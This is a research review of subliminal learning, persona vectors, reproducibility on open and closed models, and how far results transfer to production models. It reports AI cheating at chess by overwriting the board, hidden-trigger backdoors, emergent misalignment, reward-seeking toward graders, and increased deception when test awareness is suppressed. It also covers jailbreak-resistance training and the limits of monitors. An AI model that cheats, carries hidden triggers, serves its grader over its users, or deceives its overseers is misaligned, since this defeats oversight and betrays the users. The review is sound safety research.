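Van der Weijden and colleagues measure the effect with log-odds ratios. In one case, the Qwen control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the students of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the calculation is

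control odds = 0.0006 / 0.9994 ≈ 0.0006

trait odds = 0.78 / 0.22 ≈ 3.55

log-odds ratio = ln(3.55 / 0.0006) ≈ 8.7

They give about 8.6, presumably from unrounded rates. The odds rose nearly 6,000-fold. But the measure can make trivial changes look large. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% has a log-odds ratio of 2.3, compared with only 1.25 for a rise from 30% to 60%.

Some of Trump's gain could come from Qwen refusing less often to discuss politicians. It refused 20% to 25% of these questions before training on a trait teacher's lists and fewer afterward, but the drop is too small to explain most of the 78-point difference.

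**Contrary results.** Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals. One reason may be that the training disrupted how the students answered. Only about half of their answers to the animal questions were valid, compared with 99% for the control students, and that alone could halve how often they named any animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many students reply "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, yet still bring up the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions, so one-word questions can miss much of the effect.

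Van der Weijden and colleagues also expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because single digits can encode less about a teacher's preference than numbers up to 999. In Qwen, the effect instead grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, for every animal except the panda. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal. This would fit the theory, which requires only that the teacher's trait affects its outputs, however little those outputs can encode.

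The five seeds changed the student's initial adapter and the order of its training data, but each teacher's five students all trained on the same lists. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief et al.) found that the random seed used to generate the lists matters much more than the seed used in training. A result for one animal could therefore reflect chance in how its lists were generated, which the five seeds don't test. The difference between Qwen and Ministral is harder to explain this way because it holds for many traits.

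### Training settings and differences between families

Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever protects Ministral might help developers avoid the problem. But they used the same training settings for all three models, and other studies show how much the settings matter.

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank in Qwen2.5-7B and found that subliminal learning peaked at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, so they concluded it was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

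Full fine-tuning also worked once Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists. Training on 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect, because the student memorized them. They think anything that makes memorizing harder, such as a low rank, more data or a penalty on large changes to the weights, pushes the student toward simpler ways to fit the lists, like becoming fond of cats. They report the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setup, so their figures show what can happen more than what usually does, but they are enough to show that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

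Results also conflict on which training algorithms produce the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that it needs an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and that it fails with plain gradient descent. But Feng and colleagues got it to work with plain gradient descent after increasing the number of different lists to 100,000, and Tang, Anand and Paulo got it to work with plain gradient descent in the small Pythia-160M, even with full fine-tuning.

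An evaluator can also miss the effect by changing the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default one. In students trained with the default prompt, most of the effect came from what the adapter did at the word "Qwen".

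Researchers' results conflict most clearly on Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues found no effect, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that its student models named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists per animal, three times as many as Nief and colleagues, and chose training settings separately for each model.

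*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) helps explain how a model can appear immune to subliminal learning. Two Llama 3 students barely changed, even at the best learning rate tried. But a method that searches for text to explain the data could still approximately recover the teacher's prompt from the lists the students were trained on, so the data contained a signal that the students did not learn. Tang, Anand and Paulo likewise found that some checkpoints of Pythia-160M were better teachers than students.

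| Model | Where the effect appeared | Where it was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA students in all the main studies; full fine-tuning with 500,000 lists (Feng and colleagues) | Full fine-tuning with 25,800 lists or fewer |
| Gemma 3 4B | LoRA students (Nief and colleagues, van der Weijden and colleagues) | Weaker than Qwen (Blank and colleagues, van der Weijden and colleagues) |
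| Llama 3.1 8B | Nearly 100% (Hadley and Gultepe); above baseline with LoRA and Adam (Blank and colleagues) | None (Nief and colleagues) |
| OLMo-3 7B | Above baseline with LoRA and Adam (Blank and colleagues) | None with full fine-tuning (Blank and colleagues) |
| Ministral-8B | | Almost none (van der Weijden and colleagues) |

Tests with 10,000 lists and one learning rate are too little evidence to call Ministral immune. The gap between Qwen and Gemma is better established because two groups found it. Small effects may also be common across models. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a bias toward one answer letter in multiple-choice questions and found transfer in 7 of 8 models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

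### What carries the trait

Blank and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, think that the student learns a steering vector. They computed a vector by taking the difference between a model's average activations under a cat-loving system prompt and under a neutral one, much as the earlier group did to make persona vectors. When they removed this direction from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire the trait when the researchers steered the teacher with the vector instead of prompting it. The students' activations also shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

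The vector also predicted which preferences students would acquire. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, students generally acquired the preferences that steering could induce. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students acquired none of these preferences.

On this account, adding the cat vector makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The link between cats and particular numbers is a quirk of that model. The filter removes talk of cats but leaves the numbers, and a student from the same model can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This account also repairs part of the theory, because adding a constant vector to a layer works like changing a bias term, so a prompted teacher behaves approximately like a model whose weights have moved by some *d*.

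To test whether the link between trait and numbers is accidental, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the numbers reflected real associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have obscured them. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in the first-generation Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 10 random seeds. This supports the idea that accidental connections carry much of the signal, but it doesn't show that they carry all of it. Noise might also make a model easier to influence in general.

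Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. They found that the student's activations shifted along a steering vector when that vector had given the teacher its trait, but not when a system prompt had. Training a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's lists also failed. Differences in measurement may partly explain the disagreement. Blank and colleagues looked at the point where the model's answer begins and compared the student with its own teacher's prompt vector. Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the answer and used a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from the direction that a cat-loving system prompt produces.

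### Related traits and learned skills

A student may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 traits from a category, such as colors, and measured how each student's preference for all 30 changed. For a teacher with trait *z* and a possible answer *z*′, they computed

*T*(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions of ln [*p*(*z*′ after training) / *p*(*z*′ before training)]

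Entries with *z* = *z*′ measure the usual effect, and the others measure side effects. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". The probabilities of similar traits rose together for colors, cities and animals in five models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families.

The teacher's own trait gained the most in nearly 25% of 900 cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected if it had no advantage over the 29 other traits. In the remaining 75.3%, some other trait gained more. Transfer therefore favors the teacher's trait but also spreads to related ones. This spread might also help explain why van der Weijden and colleagues saw some animals lose ground, if their student models shifted toward similar animals instead.

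*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether subliminal learning can also transmit skills and more complicated behaviors. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original study. They ran four experiments on newer Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters.

**Letter counting.** A teacher trained to count letters in a string of words answered 11,000 everyday requests, with anything about counting or spelling filtered out. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When only the attention layers were trained in both teacher and student, the student scored 59.8%.

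The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task no model could have seen in pretraining. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the teacher scored 0.92, its student 0.38 and the best linear prediction 0.27. The transfer worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student that saw only the teacher's text scored 0, although it learned to answer in the right format.

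The teacher had a hidden trigger: it answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists and the accompanying probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists to reach 17%, and its rate fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

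**Cheating at chess.** The team steered a teacher to cheat against a chess program, for example by overwriting the board state. Students trained on the teacher's number lists, again with token probabilities, cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers.

The chess result is the most worrying because it involves misconduct in a multi-step task very different from number lists. But most of these experiments gave the student more information than the original protocol did, and training only the attention layers is unusual in practice. Dubiński and colleagues say their results show that such transfer is possible, not how often it would happen in a real product.

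They also tested Blank and colleagues' explanation by training a steering vector directly on the random function. The vector matched the student on ordinary inputs (0.39 against 0.38). On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's result fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. A single vector at one layer therefore doesn't capture everything the student learned. Vectors at several layers might do better, as they did when Heyman and Vandeputte steered for personality traits.

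### Transfer between different models

The original group found that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. An owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Some open-model results support this. Blank and colleagues found that a model steered with its own trait vector gets better at predicting number lists it wrote with that trait. Steering OLMo-3 this way made it worse at predicting Qwen2.5's lists. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on answers from the Qwen letter-counting teacher, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when they taught it directly.

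Other results don't fit a strict rule. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran the most systematic test, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They found that the published Pythia models meant to have different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they retrained two models to get a real comparison.

A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. Every condition had far more successes than expected by chance.

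| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal learning does not require a shared base model, but sharing one makes a very large difference. The table makes the unrelated pairs look better than they are, because the gains exclude the 80% or more of runs that failed. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often required training the students for so long that their general language ability suffered.

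The signal may also be simpler in small models. Tang, Anand and Paulo built lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. Number frequencies might pass between models more easily than subtle patterns within a list, in which case results from Pythia would overstate the risk for larger models.

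When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of from its text, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. But these include the probabilities of animal words, so the student can learn about bears directly, even if no animal appears in the text. In a version of this experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang, Anand and Paulo excluded animal names from training. Almost none of the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M remained, but some remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to be ordinary imitation.

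*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a post with open datasets, describes clear transfer of preferences between model families through ordinary text. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered everyday requests while prompted to love Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Keyword filters and then GPT-5-mini removed answers that seemed to hint at the target. Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B, trained on the remaining answers, still acquired the preferences about as readily as Gemma itself.

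However, the remaining text was still related to each teacher's subject. When asked for a color to describe joy, the Catholic teacher said "gold", and the New York teacher recommended public transit for climate change. The students' errors were also related to the subject, as some students of the Stalin teacher became fond of Lenin instead. One commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples from each dataset, without the most obvious ones. It correctly identified the United Kingdom and New York and guessed Russia for Stalin, but failed to identify Catholicism and Reagan.

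Another commenter objected to calling this subliminal learning and proposed "subtle generalization". The distinction resolves most of the conflict over whether teacher and student must share a base model. Any model trained on enough text about churches will associate gold with Catholicism, so text can carry the preference from one model family to another. But the link between owls and a particular number may exist only in one model and those closely related to it. The shared-base requirement is too strong as a universal rule, but it describes strong transfer through number lists fairly well.

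The distinction also affects how a developer might detect the problem. A monitor built on a different model has some chance of recognizing the associations that transmit a preference if the preference can pass between unrelated models, but it may have nothing to detect if only models related to the teacher can pick the preference up.

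## What outsiders can rerun, and for how long

Much of the evidence on persona vectors and subliminal learning comes from researchers who reran or extended the original groups' experiments. The experiments they could run depended on their access to the model. With a closed model, timing also matters because the company can withdraw access. By December 2026, OpenAI had closed most of the fine-tuning service used to produce several of the best-known results.

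### Four kinds of check

Rerunning the original code on the same weights tests whether the reported result is right. If the rerun fails, someone probably made a mistake or left something out of the description. Heyman and Vandeputte came close to this check when they repeated the persona vector procedure on the original Qwen and Llama models.

Rerunning an experiment on the same model with different traits or tasks tests how far the result extends. Subbiah and colleagues found that many style vectors had weaker effects on summaries than on short questions. This shows a limit of steering, but it doesn't make the earlier results wrong.

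A result may also depend on how one company trained its models, which is why it helps to test another model family. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested subliminal learning in Ministral and found almost no effect, although different training settings might have changed that.

Finally, researchers can try to trace an effect to the original training data. This requires a fully open model.

| Check | Prompting through an API | Fine-tuning through an API | Downloaded weights | Fully open model |
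|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, same weights | Prompting experiments, until the company retires the model | Training experiments too, until the service ends | Yes | Yes |
| New traits or tasks | Through prompts | Through prompts and training data | Yes, including work on activations | Yes, including work on activations |
| Another model family | Only models on sale | Only models that a company lets customers train | Any downloadable model | Only a few families |
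| Tracing to training data | No | Only to the customer's own dataset | Only to the experimenter's own dataset | Yes, including pretraining data |

### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages and retiring the models that customers trained with it. The company's email to customers, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, calls this "winding down".

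| Date | What outsiders lose on OpenAI's platform |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Fine-tuning, for organizations that had never used it |
| July 2, 2026 | Fine-tuning, for organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano and every fine-tuned copy of it |
| January 6, 2027 | New fine-tuning jobs, for the remaining active customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned copies |

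The July rule was probably harder on researchers than on businesses, because a company with a product queries its fine-tuned model every day, while a research group may stop when it finishes a paper. A group that ran its last query in April 2026 could no longer train anything in July, even to answer a reviewer.

GPT-4.1 nano is the smallest member of the model family that the original group used for its main subliminal learning experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23 as the shutdown date for the model and its fine-tuned versions. By November, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Batista (2026), in the Brazilian trade-press article *Fim de uma era*, reports that the October 23 shutdowns went ahead, but names other models as examples. GPT-4.1 nano has therefore almost certainly been shut down, though neither source confirms this directly.

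If so, nobody can use GPT-4.1 nano as a teacher or student through OpenAI's standard API, or ask new questions of students already trained from it. Later work suggested better questions, such as the everyday ones that Feng and colleagues asked their Qwen students, but it would be too late to try them on a GPT-4.1 nano student.

Outsiders will soon be unable to rerun the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o. An active customer can still repeat it, but a copy trained on January 5 would be available for only nine days. After January 14, anyone who wants to check the 20% rate of misaligned answers will have to use saved answers or a different model. Self-serve customers won't be able to fine-tune the models OpenAI recommends as replacements.

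If an experiment only prompts a closed model, researchers can still rerun part of it after losing access to the model, provided someone saved the output. Rechecking whether an owl preference can pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen requires number lists from GPT-4.1 prompted to prefer owls. Any customer can generate these lists until January 14, and anyone who has them can train Qwen students on them at any time afterward.

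OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-4.1 nano but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Peer review can easily take longer than three months, so a model used in a submitted paper might be retired before reviewers ask for another experiment.

Some people may still be able to repeat the work, though. OpenAI's own staff could presumably still run the models, and the company offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, had a later schedule. As of June 2026, it planned to let existing customers train GPT-4.1 nano until at least April 14, 2027, and GPT-4o until at least April 1, 2027, with the trained copies running until October 2027. New customers would lose access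 to training when the base models retired in October 2026. A few groups may have some extra months if Microsoft has kept to that schedule and its training settings are close enough to OpenAI's.

In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer expected to switch to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

### What downloaded weights preserve

Anyone who saved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2025 still has exactly the same weights, whatever Alibaba does. The saved copy preserves the most important part of an experiment and lets outsiders run every kind of check except tracing effects to the original training data.

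Open weights help less if the model is too big for a group to run. Microsoft planned to stop offering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in June 2026 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in July. Losing the Llama model hardly matters to researchers, since an 8-billion-parameter model runs on one GPU. DeepSeek-V3.1, which Schreiber and Goldstein used to study emergent misalignment, needs a server of high-memory GPUs. Many groups can use a model of that size only through a hosting company, and if every host drops it, they will be little better off than former users of GPT-4.1 nano.

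Automated judges may be the weakest part of a rerun on open weights, because many of these studies use a closed model to score the open model's answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score traits in OLMo-3 and GPT-4o to label different kinds of evil and sycophancy. Subbiah and colleagues used the same two models to score writing styles. OpenAI will retire both models on January 14.

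Replacing the judge could change the results even if the tested model stays the same. The usual test for emergent misalignment has a cutoff of 30, so if a new judge scored every answer 4 points lower, all the coherent answers between 30 and 34 would be counted as misaligned. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by publishing the original answers, so a later team can score the old and new answers with the same judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared their judge with human ratings and with a judge from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. The favorite-animal test doesn't have this problem, because it only counts how often a student names the animal.

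**Software** changes too. The programs that run a model put the conversation into the model's chat format and may insert a default system prompt. The system prompt can decide the outcome of a subliminal learning experiment, as it did for the Qwen student that named wolves under one system prompt but hardly ever under another. A careful rerun needs the exact prompts and software versions as well as the weights. Even then, the answers may not match word for word, because models usually pick tokens at random and different hardware rounds numbers differently. Researchers should therefore compare rates over many answers.

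**Licenses** are a smaller risk. Alibaba can't revoke the Apache 2.0 license on Qwen2.5-7B for people who already have the model and follow the license's terms. Meta can end a user's Llama license only if the user breaks its terms. A new law could be a bigger obstacle. Some American officials reportedly wanted to ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, and such a ban could have legally barred American companies from rerunning experiments on Qwen.

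**Undisclosed training data** limits reruns from the start. Outsiders cannot find out when an "evil" direction appeared during Qwen's pretraining by rerunning experiments on the model, though a study of fully open models can show this for those models.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) through the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The usual method is to instruct the model to be evil, but base models don't reliably follow that instruction. The researchers instead described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, then had the model continue a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet.

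The typical length of a model's activations also changes a lot during pretraining, so a vector that is strong at one checkpoint might be negligible at another. The researchers corrected for this by scaling each vector to the model they were steering:

*h* ← *h* + *cμ* · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *μ* is the average length of that model's activations at the chosen layer. For example, if *c* is 0.2 and the average length is 10 at an early checkpoint and 50 at a later one, the formula adds vectors of length 2 and 10. Each is a fifth of the average length at its checkpoint, so the results are comparable.

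The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. Vectors may exist earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached roughly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, whereas humor requires skills the model is still learning.

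Apertus can't confirm such an early date. Its first public checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining, and it already had persona vectors by then.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be much closer to perpendicular. But some of the similarity may arise because activations generally tend to vary in certain directions, which Drake and Eberstadt had to correct for in their own comparisons. The steering results are better evidence that the directions persist, since even very early vectors could bring out the traits in OLMo-3's finished chat model.

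The one important exception was evil in Apertus, where vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". This fits most of their results but seems too strong for this case.

The researchers also used OLMo-3's post-training checkpoints to see which stage suppresses each trait. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced the effect of steering toward impoliteness, probably because the examples were polite. The effects of steering toward evil and sycophancy fell only when the model trained on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. With Llama or Qwen, an outsider can compare the base and chat models but usually can't separate the effects of the training stages between them.

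The way the models expressed a trait also changed as pretraining went on. Sadism, meaning harm for pleasure, became more common in both models' evil answers. OLMo-3's sycophantic answers became less likely to avoid a user's problematic views by being indirect, but Apertus's did not.

A vector might capture only the way the researchers described Alex, so they also extracted evil vectors from dialogue and from stories, and tested all three kinds of vector on all three kinds of text. Steering significantly raised the evil score in eight of the nine combinations. The average increases ranged from 4 to 26 points out of 100, so the vectors work across formats, but sometimes weakly.

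This study shows when persona vectors form but not which documents cause them, and the researchers list that as a next step. OLMo's public data makes a direct test possible. A group could remove suspect documents, retrain the model from the beginning and see whether the evil vector still appears. It wouldn't need to repeat all of pretraining, because the evil vector forms so early. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first 12 billion tokens would require roughly

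6 × 7,000,000,000 × 12,000,000,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do this in about 350 hours, which would cost about $1,000 at $3 an hour. Many university groups could afford that, though the result would apply only to the early form of the vector.

### Outside access to production models

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to study its production models in similar depth. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic pledged in 2026 to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot projects with outside organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

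Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether training encourages this behavior, which is a question about generalization. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests how useful such access can be. In that work, models increasingly favored what their grader wanted over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning progressed.

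Apollo Research has also argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that testing only a finished model is inadequate. Some recent incidents began much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught them. Evaluators of a production model therefore need something like OLMo's intermediate checkpoints, which anyone can download.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said it was not getting the access it expected. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. Researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, also thought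 Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to.

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, disputed Meinke's statement, calling it a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen also objected to Apollo trying to influence the decision while discussions continued. His remarks don't establish how much access Apollo has. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might expand that access, and the two organizations were still talking as of December 5.

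The other pilots also seem limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, and Transluce has said that it does not have the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

Even if Apollo had full access, others could not repeat its findings without access of their own. Apollo plans to publish its reports and may describe the limits on its work, but OpenAI can remove confidential information. Another group would have to trust the reports or negotiate its own access, while anyone who doubts a result on Qwen2.5-7B can download the model and test the result.

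## Do findings on open models hold for production systems?

Rerunning an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B can show whether a result about that model is right, but most people who worry about AI safety care more about Claude, GPT and Gemini. Production models differ from small open ones in ways that could change how they generalize. They are usually larger, and developers put them through more reinforcement learning, much of it on long tasks that involve tools. Developers also train them to have a particular character and surround them with safeguards.

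Few studies directly compare open models with production systems, and their results are mixed. Of the differences between them, reinforcement learning has the strongest evidence of an effect on generalization. There is some evidence about scale and very little about character training or safeguards.

### The same method on open and production models

Google DeepMind can make unusually clean comparisons because it has both open and closed models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to four open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a production model. The methods were meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes and to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies.

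Their methods use pairs of prompts. A "clean" prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer two answers, while the "wrapped" version adds that the user likes the wrong one. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations instead. It minimizes

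*L* = average over tokens and layers of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

where *h* is an activation in the model during training and *h*₀ is the matching activation in the original model. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The researchers compared these methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one.

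BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well in both Gemma and Gemini. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 64%. All the methods made every model more resistant to jailbreaks, but BCT stopped many more attacks than ACT. On one set of jailbreaks, BCT cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%.

Gemini resisted attacks better after BCT than after ACT, but it also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Across two sets of attacks, it complied an average of 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. It answered 75.5% of the harmless requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT, though the exact difference is uncertain because the tests used only 191 harmless prompts in total.

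The direction of the methods' effects carried over better than their ranking. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B but was the worst method for Gemini, so a developer who tested only the small model might have chosen the wrong method for Gemini. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes a poorly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation for the difference.

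This may be close to a best case for transfer. Gemma and Gemini come from the same company and probably have more in common than Qwen and Claude do. Irpan and colleagues also turned off Gemini's thinking mode, so their results don't show how the methods affect a model that reasons at length before answering. And although they had access to Gemini's weights, they used Gemma for most of their analysis of why the methods work, such as testing whether BCT brings activations closer together. (It doesn't, which suggests that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy in different ways.)

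**From Qwen to Claude.** Anthropic made a similar comparison with a less encouraging result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

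The best possible score here is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher's score and the best possible one, so the PGR is 0.75.

The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97.

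The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. It improved Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The measured preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B.

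The method that failed to transfer to Claude had scored a PGR of 0.78 on Qwen, according to the study's technical post. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls it the agents' most effective method, but another method scored 0.97, and the post reports no test of that one on Claude. A single failed transfer is weak evidence about open models in general, though Anthropic did conclude more generally that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with.

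**Stronger effects in production models.** Results from open models can also understate a problem. Training on insecure code produced misaligned answers about ten times as often in GPT-4.1 as in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a researcher who had seen only the Qwen result might not have pursued it. Scale may be part of the reason, since Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in very large open models. However, GPT-4.1 was also trained differently.

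### Persona vectors and Claude

Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of persona vectors on Claude, even though the method takes little compute and its staff have the necessary access. The published work on the assistant axis also covers only open models. Anthropic may have run such tests privately, so the lack of a published result isn't evidence that the method fails on Claude.

Anthropic uses related methods on its production models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the internal representations behind destructive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral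 wrongdoing", which are similar to the traits that persona vectors describe.

An experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to the persona vector method. Anthropic used three contrastive vectors to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then checked whether the model behaved worse. Deception increased slightly more than it had in earlier Claude models, though Anthropic considered the effect modest. The experiment shows that steering can affect behavior in a production model, but not whether a sycophancy vector would work as well in Claude as in Qwen, or whether preventative steering would have the same side effects.

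### What long reinforcement learning changes

Some questions about generalization require checkpoints from a lab's own training run. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) had access to such checkpoints from OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

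In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Either way, it behaves the same as long as the grader rewards the right things, so ordinary tests can't show which one it learned.

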